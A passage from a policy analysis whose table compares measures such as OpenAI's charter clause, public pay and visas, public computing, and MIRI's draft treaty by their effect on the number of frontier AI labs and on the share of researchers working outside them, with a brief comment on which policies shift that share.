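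| OpenAI's charter clause | Falls by one | Unchanged | Not known to have been used |
| Higher public pay, fellowships and secondments | Unchanged | Rises if recruits come from labs or were bound for them | Working in Britain; less stable in the United States |
| Visas tied to universities and evaluators | Unchanged | Rises | Partly in place in the United States, but expensive |
| Public computing | Unchanged at present budgets | Rises if it keeps people from joining labs | US pilot has supported more than 400 teams |
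| MIRI's draft treaty | Falls to zero if it works | Rises to 100% by definition, though many people may leave the field | Draft only |

The policies on pay, visas and public computing in the table raise the share of researchers working outside frontier labs without adding another such lab. If the same people left to start a frontier lab, they would add a competitor without changing that share.
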